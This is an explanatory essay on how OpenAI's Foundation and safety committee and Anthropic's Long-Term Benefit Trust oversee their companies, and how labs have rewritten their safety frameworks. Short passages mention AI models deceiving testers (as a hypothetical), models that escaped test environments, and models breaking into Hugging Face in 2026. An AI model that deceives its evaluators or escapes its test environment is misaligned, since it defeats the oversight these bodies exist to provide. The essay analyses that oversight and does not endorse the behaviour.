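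The second is that directors can treat financial losses as harm to the mission. A director could argue that a delay would give the lead to a less careful rival or shrink the Foundation's charitable work. If halting a model cut the company's value by $50 billion, the Foundation's 26% stake would lose $13 billion. The Foundation had planned to spend at least $1 billion on grants in a year, so a director could sincerely describe the loss as 13 years of giving. The Foundation also has a financial reason to want fast growth, because it holds a warrant that brings it significant extra equity only if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

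Business Standard found another possible weakness in OpenAI's tax filings. The mission statement on the 2024 form omits the word "safely", which earlier versions included. The article, written by a scholar of nonprofit accountability, calls this a significant shift. Fried thinks it matters little because the attorneys general still require OpenAI to focus on safety and security. He is probably right about the legal effect, since the memorandum refers to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not the one on its tax form.

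OpenAI also promised to make senior staff available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and the Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before agreeing to weaken its own rights. The two sides would settle disputes in the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the memorandum alone. Still, the attorney general relies heavily on information from OpenAI, and two state offices with many other duties are unlikely to notice a badly run test.

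### The Safety and Security Committee

A committee of the Foundation's directors handles these questions. In May 2024 OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee, which at first could only make recommendations. Chief executive Sam Altman was a member (OpenAI, 2024), so he was helping to oversee his own decisions.

Altman left the committee that September. Fortune (2024) reported that Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair and that the committee gained authority to delay launches. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led US Cyber Command; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

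The 2025 agreements preserved these powers. The committee can require safeguards and halt a release even if the model stays below every threshold in OpenAI's own framework. This is valuable because thresholds cover only dangers that someone anticipated. If a model scored below High in every category but kept lying to its testers, the Safety Advisory Group might find no rule against releasing it, but Kolter's committee could still stop the release.

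OpenAI also promised a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. A release that needs approval waits until the committee has finished, while one that the committee can only object to goes ahead unless members learn about the problem in time. OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders cannot tell how the approval works or which actions need it. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI last fully revised six months before the restructuring, does not mention the power to halt a release.

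### How separate the two boards are

The Foundation supervises the company, but most of its directors also sit on the company's board. In July 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced two additions to both boards: David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the bank BNY and a former chief risk officer of Goldman Sachs. In September, it announced that Paul Christiano, the safety researcher whom Anthropic had credited with the idea behind its first framework, would join the Foundation's board and the committee. He attends the company's board meetings only as an observer. If nobody else has joined or left, the seats are as follows.

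| Directors | Foundation board | Company board | Safety and Security Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor, Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Vélez, Vince | Vote | Vote | No seat |
| D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman | Vote | Vote | Vote |
| Kolter, Christiano | Vote | Observer | Vote |

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, including Altman, also vote on the company board they are supposed to oversee. If the Foundation decides by simple majority, it needs six votes to replace the company's directors, and at least four of those would have to come from people who sit on both boards.

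The committee is better placed to halt a release since Christiano joined. Before then, a majority was three of four members, so Kolter needed the votes of two members from the company's board. A majority is now three of five, so Kolter and Christiano together need only one of those votes.

OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because directors who attend the company's meetings hear about problems early, and a completely separate board might learn only what management chose to tell it. But Kolter already has the right to attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and to receive the safety information its directors get, so a director can be well informed without voting on the company's business.

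The attorneys general had asked for a little more separation. Delaware gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who do not sit on the company's board. Christiano's appointment met that condition about a month before the deadline. The California memorandum refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair. It is unclear whether this covers a newcomer or means that one of the directors serving in October 2025 had to leave the company's board.

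Fried says that Altman selected the current board. This may be too simple, since not all the directors who voted to dismiss him left, but a board formed as part of his return was likely to be friendlier to him than the one it replaced. Vélez and Vince also run companies that are OpenAI customers. This does not prove bad judgement, but a director whose bank depends on OpenAI's products has a business reason to want the next model soon.

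The Foundation's staffing may matter more than any of this. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), an audit by a group of critics, found no public evidence in September that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. Lopatto and Field (2026), covering the Musk trial, report that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. If the critics are right, a handful of part-time directors with no staff of their own review the work of these 200 people, and must rely on the company's employees for almost all their information.

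The Foundation could quickly fix a shortage of staff. Under the memorandum, the company must supply the staff and services the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. A shortage would therefore mean that the Foundation's directors had not insisted on more. Taylor's testimony at the trial may explain why. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he described it as a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The question was about research, not oversight, but Taylor chairs both boards, and his description is strange for a body that can halt any release on safety grounds.

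### What the committee has done

In November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel may have one of the most*). Six months later, when he had to answer under oath, he said the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said the company had not pushed back.

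The two delays are some evidence, and the best available, that the nonprofit's control is real. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen had called that control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The delays also show why a committee can succeed where the 2023 board failed. A delay costs a few weeks of revenue and threatens nobody's job, so employees have no reason to revolt.

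But Kolter gave few details about the delays, which the public learned of only because Musk sued. Holding back a flagship model for two months against the company's wishes would be much stronger evidence of the committee's power than asking for three more days of testing on a minor product. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee or that the committee asks for little.

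The committee's part in the events of summer 2026 is even less clear. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation into how its models broke into Hugging Face. It did not say whether members had known about earlier times models had escaped their test environments, or whether they had any part in the decision to keep testing.

In October, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote an open letter to the board, the committee and other internal bodies, asking OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to protect open discussion of safety. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI's research leaders replied that the three had broken rules on sensitive information and that their dismissal had nothing to do with raising concerns. Outsiders cannot judge who is right.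 A public finding from the committee would have carried more weight than a statement from the managers who made the disputed decision.

Not For Private Gain checked twenty of OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general. Although the group had opposed the restructuring, it found no clear breach. It judged that OpenAI was keeping five commitments and presumed that it was keeping eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise, so the results reflect OpenAI's secrecy as much as its conduct. The group listed three as possible breaches: the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions, the duty to give the Foundation enough resources, and the requirement that most company directors be independent. It counted the rest as partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

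OpenAI's first annual report on its mission was due around the end of October 2026. The group asked OpenAI to disclose in the report when the committee had used its powers, what staff the committee had, and what OpenAI had told it about the incidents before the Hugging Face attack.

### Before a stock market listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 but had not settled the timing (Wehner 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). By October it planned to list in 2027 (WHDH, *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever as CEO warns of*). There was no public sign by September that OpenAI had changed the Foundation's rights to prepare for a listing. It had not amended the company's charter since the restructuring, but it had not confirmed that the Foundation's Class N powers and the committee's contract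 would survive a listing.

Fried expects that OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if investors' objections to its structure make it hard to list at a reasonable valuation. He worries that the Foundation's directors are as free as the 2023 board to do something very costly, and that buyers of public shares would have no vote on who the directors are. A listing would also make that freedom harder to use, because a public share price could fall by a tenth within minutes of a dismissal. In 2023, OpenAI's investors had to argue with the board in private for several days.

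The Foundation's board can give up its Class N stock, and nine of its eleven members are also directors of the company that would be selling the shares. California's attorney general would get 21 days' notice to review any plan to remove the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, but would have no automatic veto. If OpenAI went ahead over an objection, the state would have to ask a court to stop it.

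## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman that November, Anthropic's investors and clients kept asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. TIME reports that he told everyone it could not. Unlike the directors who dismissed Altman, who had no duty to make money for investors, directors elected by the Trust must weigh stockholders' returns. Anthropic also gave its stockholders a way to change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

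The features that reassured investors by making a crisis like OpenAI's unlikely may also make the Trust too weak to stop Anthropic from doing something profitable but dangerous.

### A trust with no beneficiaries

Trustees usually manage property for particular people, such as someone's children, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. Delaware also allows purpose trusts, in which the trustees serve a stated purpose instead. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, and its purpose mirrors the company's. Its trustees must use their powers to make Anthropic balance profit against its mission and the interests of the people it affects.

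The Trust serves an aim and has no beneficiaries who could sue to enforce it, so someone else needs that right. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, explain that it belongs to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. The three are lawyers who helped design the Trust for the company, so they know its details well but are not neutral about its merits.

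This arrangement gives stockholders stronger legal protection than the public. Stockholders could sue if the trustees disregarded their returns entirely, but only the company and its stockholders could sue if the trustees disregarded the public, and they would often have little reason to. The public benefit corporation has the same gap in enforcement.

The Trust began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that Anthropic wrote into its first major investment documents in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and the company used the time before then to redesign it. Anthropic then created the Class T share, which lets the trustees elect and remove certain directors. The trustees were to elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three.

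Anthropic gave two reasons for phasing in the Trust's power. It wanted time to correct an untested design, and it thought a young company works best with few people to consult, while a mature one with large effects on society needs more checks. The last step was due on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The funding condition was met first, so the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board in November 2024.

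Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees now choose their own successors, but must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. They serve one-year terms, which the lawyers justify as a way for trustees to reassess one another often. Short terms make it easy to drop a trustee who does no work, but they also let the other trustees drop one who keeps asking unwelcome questions.

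The trustees' main advantage over a risk officer who holds equity is that they lose no money when a release is delayed. CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* reports that trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic.

Trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose. The company can refuse to protect customers' confidential information, or if a request would take effort or expense far out of proportion to its benefit. Trustees also get advance notice of certain major corporate actions. The charter in force in 2024, for example, gave them five calendar days to respond before Anthropic sold or transferred stock carrying half or more of the voting power. In that time they could object, and perhaps start replacing directors, but the notice did not give them the power to veto the transaction.

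Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the trustees also receive the company's risk reports, must approve some of them, and help arrange outside review. They do not run the company, and in 2023 Anthropic expected them to stay out of ordinary commercial strategy and focus on extreme events, for instance by ensuring that leaders had reason to test models carefully for catastrophic risks rather than put being first in the market above everything else.

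### Trustees and directors since 2023

The table lists the main changes.

| Date | Trustees | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic announces Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah (chair), Paul Christiano and Zach Robinson | |
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves | |
| April 2024 | Christiano leaves | |
| May 2024 | | Anthropic announces the Trust's election of Jay Kreps |
| 2025 | Richard Fontaine joins | The Trust appoints Reed Hastings |
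| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins; Bahl and Robinson finish their terms | |
| February 2026 | | Chris Liddell joins |
| April 2026 | | The Trust appoints Vas Narasimhan; Anthropic announces a Trust-appointed majority |
| May 2026 | | Kreps leaves |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke joins | |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins | |

The Trust was slow to use its main power, the right to elect a majority of Anthropic's board. It held that right from November 2024, but Anthropic did not announce a Trust-elected majority until 14 April 2026, 17 months later, though still well within the four years the company had promised in 2023. The majority lasted 38 days, until Kreps, a software executive, stepped down on 22 May.

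Ewan Kingston, a professor who studies business ethics, counted six directors after Kreps left, three chosen by the Trust and three by the stockholders. Under the March 2025 version of Anthropic's charter, the chief executive had a second vote to break ties, except where he had a conflict of interest. If that clause was still in force in May 2026, the stockholders' side could have won most tied votes.

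One of the four directors who made up the independent Trust's majority in April may have been a founder of Anthropic. When Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House, joined the board in February, Anthropic did not mention the Trust, although it had done so for Kreps and Hastings. Kingston at first concluded that the Trust had appointed Liddell. He later thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei, its co-founder and president and the chief executive's sister, as a Trust appointee.

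Matheny and Christiano have left the Trust. Matheny ran the think tank RAND, and Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, which works on keeping AI systems under human control. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices on the site AI Lab Watch, regarded them as the Trust's two AI safety experts. In 2024 he complained, in updates to his post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, that the Trust had not replaced either of them. Christiano has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

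The later trustees are distinguished in other fields. Fontaine is a national security expert, Cuéllar was a justice of California's Supreme Court, and Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. Stubbs is a physicist who belonged to one of the teams that discovered the accelerating expansion of the universe, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Kingston thought the Trust covered foreign policy and economic disruption well and the loss of control over AI less well, though he noted that Bernanke had endorsed a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Zvi wrote more bluntly in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

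Trustees choose directors and do not have to judge models themselves, but they may need technical knowledge to tell when a director has failed. Bernanke has presumably learned a lot about which people stay calm in a crisis, which should help him choose directors. But suppose Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer told the board that a new model was safe, and three directors accepted a weak argument for that claim. To know that those directors should go, the trustees would have to recognise that the argument was weak. They can ask the company for technical help, but then they would be relying on employees of the people they were checking. Adding one or two trustees with a background like Christiano's would be a simple improvement.

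The number of trustees at the listing is unclear. Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* named four in July, including Cuéllar, and reported that Anthropic planned to add a fifth. Kingston, writing after Bernanke had joined, counted three and left out Cuéllar. Stubbs was therefore either the fourth or fifth trustee.

### The structure at the listing

When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who would get to say no if commercial pressure conflicted with the company's mission. By then the founders had extra votes for the first time. The Information had reported the plan before the listing, in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, as a way to help insulate them from outside stockholders.

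The founders needed the extra votes because they own little of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owns about 2% of Anthropic, one of the smallest stakes of any founder and chief executive to take a company public in recent decades. The other six founders each own almost the same number of shares, so the seven together own roughly 14%. If each share carried one vote, outside investors could easily outvote them.

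Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also found a precedent in the New York Times, where a family trust elects most of the directors. Anthropic combined extra votes for founders with a trust that elects directors.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share; 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
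| F | Founder LLC | 50.1% of general votes, however many Class A shares exist | No |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors; generally no other votes | No |
| N | Strategic partners, including Google and Amazon, and a public benefit fund | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Special matters only, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity | No |

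Google and Amazon cannot vote their Class N shares, which removes one early worry about the Trust, that they might use their large holdings to vote it down. However, Class N shares become Class A shares when the holder transfers them to an unrelated buyer, who could then vote them.

The founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, with one vote each, so four people can direct 50.1% of the general vote. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that founders can lose their place in Founder LLC if they quit, die, sell too many shares or are removed for cause. The share's special power starts to lapse once two or fewer founders or their successors remain.

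After that, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, according to KSL. With staggered terms, a hostile buyer usually has to win two annual elections to gain a majority. Directors would still have to follow provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose even if the Class T share passed to somebody with no commitment to that purpose.

The Trust's power to elect a majority of directors makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. Controlled companies are exempt from some requirements, including having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on its nominating committee. That committee limits the Trust's power to elect a majority.

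The audit and compensation committees are more independent, consisting entirely of independent directors, according to Financial Express. Narasimhan and Liddell sit on the safety and risk committee. Narasimhan is chief executive of Novartis, a drug company that has to prove its products safe before selling them. Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, was the lead independent director in October.

### Can the Trust replace the chief executive?

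The Trust can act against Dario Amodei only through the board, so it would need a majority of directors willing to dismiss him. The published accounts agree that the board has seven seats, so a majority is four.

Accounts differ on how many of the seven board seats belong to the Trust. The Straits Times, describing a draft of the prospectus in September, gave the Trust four and the stockholders three. On that count, the Trust could replace Amodei whenever it found four directors willing to vote to do so. Boston 25 News later reported in more detail that the Trust directly elects three directors and the stockholders elect three. The Trust also nominates the seventh, but can appoint or remove that person only with the consent of the nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. Zvi also described one of the Trust's seats as "trickier" than the others. The two counts are compatible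 if the first included the seventh seat in the Trust's four.

According to the later account, the Trust cannot replace the chief executive by itself. Even if it removed all three of its own directors and elected three people determined to dismiss Amodei, they would need a fourth vote. The stockholders' directors are Amodei, his sister and a third person whom the founders can elect with their 50.1%, so the fourth vote would realistically have to come from the seventh director. If Amodei recused himself because of his conflict of interest, the Trust's three directors would still be only half of the remaining six.

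The founders' control of the nominating committee favours Amodei. The committee can reject nominees who seem likely to turn against him, or reject all of them and leave the seat empty. If the board splits three to three, a motion to dismiss him fails.

The founders don't control the board either. If the Trust's three directors oppose a release, the founders' three need the seventh director's vote to overrule them. The seventh director may be quite free once in the seat, because the founders can remove that person only if the Trust agrees, and the Trust can do so only if the committee agrees. An independent-minded seventh director would be the most powerful member of the board, though a timid one would leave the chief executive safe from removal.

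This count assumes that directors vote the way the body that elected them wants, but they may not. All seven owe duties to the company, and the Trust cannot instruct its directors how to vote. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in the Boston 25 News article, points out that trustees who disagree with their directors have to make the effort to remove them, and may be unable to remove a majority.

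Removing three directors would still be serious, because a listed company has to disclose changes to its board and investors would want to know why three directors had left at once. The threat alone might delay a dangerous release, though nobody outside Anthropic and the Trust knows whether the Trust has ever made such a threat.

### Who can change the Trust

Stein-Perlman's original objection, in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, was that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. If enough stockholders can abolish the Trust, its trustees may avoid decisions those stockholders oppose.

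Anthropic had always disclosed this power. The trustees could make most changes by agreement with the stockholders or, in the early years, with the directors. But a large enough supermajority of stockholders could act without the trustees. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" for an experimental structure and planned to raise the required majority over time. It did not publish the percentages required.

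Stein-Perlman found them by ordering the charter from the State of Delaware. As he reported in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a change to the Trust's powers in the charter needed one of two majorities from November 2025:

- 85% of the general voting power, not counting the Trust's own share; or
- 75% of the founders' voting common stock, half of the Series A preferred stock, and 75% of the other voting preferred stock. (Preferred stock is the kind that investors usually receive in a private company, and Series A is the earliest of Anthropic's.)

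Before that date, 75% of the general vote was enough, or a simple majority of each of the three groups.

The charter also required 75% of the board to approve changes affecting the Trust. Stein-Perlman noted that this would protect the Trust well once it elected three of the five directors, since four votes would be needed and at least two would have to come from directors it had elected. He found it odd that Anthropic had spoken of stockholders acting without the trustees, and wondered whether the company meant the Trust Agreement, a separate, unpublished contract. Morley and colleagues had written that a single set of procedures covered both the charter and the agreement.

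He had also worried that stockholders could use their right to enforce the Trust to subvert it. He later reported that an independent person had told him such rights are normal in Delaware and matter only if trustees break the rules, but he had not verified this. He also said he had no background in corporate law and might have missed a well-hidden loophole, so his reading is useful mainly for the figures he quoted.

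The listing very likely changed or eliminated the second of the two majorities, because preferred stock normally converts into common stock when a company goes public, and Anthropic's new classes are all common stock. Whether stockholders can still override the Trust depends on the new charter. Zvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees to do so together, which implies that some form of override remains.

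The Class F share may not vote on changing the Trust, because its 50.1% vote applies to "general shareholder matters" and employees' Class E shares exist to vote on special matters. Whether or not it votes, other stockholders' ability to change the Trust without the founders is much the same, assuming the 85% threshold still applies and leaving Class E aside for simplicity.

If the Class F share counts, all other shares together carry 49.9% of the votes, so the other shareholders cannot reach even a simple majority without the founders. The founders start with 50.1% and add about 7 points from their own Class A shares. They need about 28 more points, which is roughly two-thirds of the remaining 43.

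If the Class F share does not count, the founders have only their ordinary shares, about 14% of the company. Their share of the vote is higher because Class N shares do not vote. If Class N made up a tenth of all shares, the founders would have 14 of every 90 votes, or 15.6%, and everyone else would have 84.4%, just short of 85%. Class N probably makes up more than a tenth, since the public benefit fund alone is due to get at least 5% of Anthropic's stock, and Google and Amazon are both large investors.

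That second margin is thin, and it could disappear. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. If they had already given away half, the other stockholders would have about 92% of the votes and could in theory reach 85%. But the old charter measured the threshold against all outstanding voting shares, so not voting had the same effect as voting against the change. Holders of about 92% of the other stockholders' votes would have to support it, and small investors often don't vote.

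Stein-Perlman's concern that outside investors might vote the Trust away is much less pressing than it was in 2024. An activist fund could once have hoped to buy enough shares to abolish the Trust, install a profit-minded board and sell at a higher price. The founders now almost certainly have enough votes to stop that. But those votes also give them more power against the Trust, and they are the people it is most likely to oppose in a dispute about safety.

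The employees' votes make this objection stronger. In 2023 OpenAI's staff helped reverse the board's decision by threatening to leave. If Zvi is right, Anthropic's founders and employees could get a similar result by voting, without risking their jobs. The employees with the most Class E votes are those who have pledged the most shares to charity, so they have less to gain personally from a high share price than ordinary investors do. But they still work for the founders, and many presumably took the job because they trust the founders' judgement.

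### Ben & Jerry's and the case for an override

Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who criticised OpenAI's structure, and his co-author Reiter argued in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben and Jerry's Risk* (2026) that a body like the Trust is workable because investors can override it.

The consumer-goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream maker known for its political activism, in 2000. *The Filing*, an anonymous blog post, gives the price as $326 million. The deal left Ben & Jerry's with an independent board that had authority over its social mission, and Unilever could appoint only a minority of that board.

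In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Several American states responded by selling their pension funds' investments in Unilever or barring new ones, although Unilever had not made the decision. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to the local licensee, who could go on selling the ice cream there, and Ben & Jerry's independent board sued Unilever. They settled at the end of that year but were back in court in 2024.

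Investors might worry because a board responsible for the values of a small subsidiary could do more financial damage to the parent than the subsidiary was worth. Unilever was worth more than $100 billion in 2021, so a 1% fall in its value would have cost its shareholders over $1 billion, about three times what Unilever had paid for Ben & Jerry's. The board could also do this damage over an issue that nobody had discussed when they signed the deal. "The world's going to change," Fried told Fortune, and he said this had happened at Ben & Jerry's.

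The risk at an AI developer is much larger, because its guardian has power over the whole company. If investors think there is a one-in-twenty chance that trustees whom nobody can overrule will destroy half of Anthropic's value, the expected loss is 2.5%, or $37.5 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Investors would pay less for the shares or insist on a weaker trust from the start. If they know that a large majority of them could overrule the trustees, they may accept trustees with real authority over any decision that wouldn't lead such a majority to step in.

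A high threshold also makes an override unlikely in small disputes. Few investors would organise a campaign to win 85% of the vote if the trustees' directors delayed a model for two months and the share price fell by 2%, but most would join one if the trustees tried to shut down a safe and profitable business for an eccentric reason. On this view, the override protects investors from rare disasters and leaves the trustees free to impose ordinary delays.

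This is a good argument for some limit on trustees, who can be wrong like anyone else. But investors cannot easily tell eccentric trustees from trustees who have seen evidence they cannot publish, because a year-long halt to a flagship model would look terrible from outside in both cases. Investors are therefore most likely to use the override when restraint is most expensive, including in some of the cases where the public most needs the trustees to prevail.

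The Ben & Jerry's board also had less control than the name "Ben and Jerry's risk" suggests. Unilever had no override of the kind Fried and Reiter favour, yet it got the ice cream back on sale by selling the business over the board's objections. The people who run a company day to day can often work around a guardian with narrower powers. Anthropic's executives are in a similar position because they control what the trustees' directors hear about first, and how soon.

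Fried and Reiter's argument also applies better to the Trust in 2023 than to the company that listed in 2026. In 2023, investors could hope to override reckless trustees by gathering enough votes, but now they almost certainly need the founders to join them. The override therefore protects investors only when the founders support using it. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that the interests of the Trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other stockholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

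Anthropic's founders share investors' losses. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a founder's 2% stake is worth $30 billion, or $6 billion once the founder has given away 80% of it. A halt that cut the company's value by a third would cost each founder $10 billion before any giving, or $2 billion after it. This should reassure investors who fear that trustees will be too cautious, but it also gives the public a reason to want trustees whom the founders cannot outvote.

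## How developers have changed their own rules

A developer that finds one of its own safety rules too burdensome can rewrite the rule instead of breaking it. The Seoul commitments allow this as long as the company explains the change publicly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all rewritten their frameworks, and all three have published versions that make some safeguards depend on what competitors do.

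### Who can change a framework

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees can argue against a change but cannot veto it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, with a record of the differences. This lets outsiders see how the policy has changed but does not guarantee them time to object, since Anthropic could change a rule and release a model that depends on the change on the same day.

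Board approval is a stronger check when the directors are independent of the executives who propose the change. Version 3.0, the largest rewrite in the policy's history, took effect seven weeks before Anthropic announced that Trust appointees made up a majority of its board, so those appointees probably could not have blocked the rewrite by themselves.

OpenAI's 2023 framework made the Preparedness team responsible for maintaining the text and recommending changes to the Safety Advisory Group, according to AGORA. The chief executive made the final decision on these changes and all other matters under the framework, but the board could reverse it. Google DeepMind's procedure for changing its framework is less clear. The company called the framework exploratory from the start, and outside analysts found the governance section it added in April 2026 thin.

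OpenAI and Anthropic now each have a separate document for legal compliance. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices meet Californian and European requirements. Its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond those requirements. Anthropic uses a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI complained that this framework is weaker than Anthropic's main policy and has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. If he is right, Anthropic could loosen its rules on internal use without changing its compliance document.

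### Anthropic's changes, version by version

The October 2024 rewrite removed the sixfold safety margin and allowed more time between some tests. The table lists other material changes, with the reasons Anthropic gave.

| Version | Old rule | New rule | Anthropic's reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A detailed list of ASL-3 safeguards | A standard to meet, with fewer specified measures | Safeguards should adapt as understanding of the risks improves | Looser |
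| 2.0 | ASL-2 security covers distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers | ASL-2 security does not cover it | Models at this level had not reached harmful thresholds | Looser |
| 2.0 | No separate threshold for AI research | A threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development | Progress could outpace the company's ability to evaluate risks | Tighter |
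| 2.1, March 2025 | Define tests for the next safety level by the time models reach the current one | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards move up a level | Thresholds do not fall naturally into levels | Looser |
| 2.1 | No weapons threshold for state programmes | A threshold for substantially helping moderately resourced states | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 | Tighter |
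| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | It need not stop any sophisticated insider, or any insider whom a state has compromised | The few employees able to steal a model add little to the risk | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Public goals, risk reports, and a duty to delay only in certain competitive situations | A pause by one company could leave the world less safe | Looser |
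| 3.2, April 2026 | The Trust has no formal part in external review | The Trust can request reviews and must approve the reviewers | None given | Tighter |
| 3.4, July 2026 | No duty to disclose that a public risk report has redactions | The company must disclose each one | Its previous report already did so | Tighter |

Anthropic's reasoning for the insider rule was that a weapons disaster of the kind ASL-3 addresses becomes likely when many people can use an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause that. This is plausible, but it assumes that a thief would keep the weights private. An insider who posted them online would give everyone an unguarded model.

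### The end of the pause pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company had measures in place to keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Jared Kaplan, who as Responsible Scaling Officer would have helped order any pause, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" (quoted in Futurism).

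Anthropic gave three reasons. Its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could not show that the risk was either low or high. It supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade governments and rivals to act too. If it was unsure whether its own model was dangerous, it had little to persuade them with. This helps explain why uncertainty was a reason to drop the pause, even though a cautious company can stop when it is unsure. Anthropic had itself applied ASL-3 without being certain it was needed.

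The second reason was political. Governments had moved slowly, and in the United States attention had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The third was that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. According to RAND's own report, its highest security level, which should stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic considered defining its higher safety levels so that it could easily meet them, but rejected this because it would have undermined the policy's purpose.

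All three reasons support a collective-action argument. If one careful developer stops while others continue, its customers and researchers can move to them, and it loses its influence over how the industry behaves. Earlier versions of the policy already let Anthropic revise key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. Version 3.0 makes that exception unnecessary because its ordinary rule lets the company continue in a close race.

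Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The company calls these goals ambitious but achievable, and says it will try not to weaken any of them just because it cannot meet them. Suppose training of a new model was due to start in June, but the security needed to protect the model from theft would not be ready until December. Anthropic would have had to delay training by six months under the old policy, but under the new one it could start in June and publicly report that it had missed its security goal.

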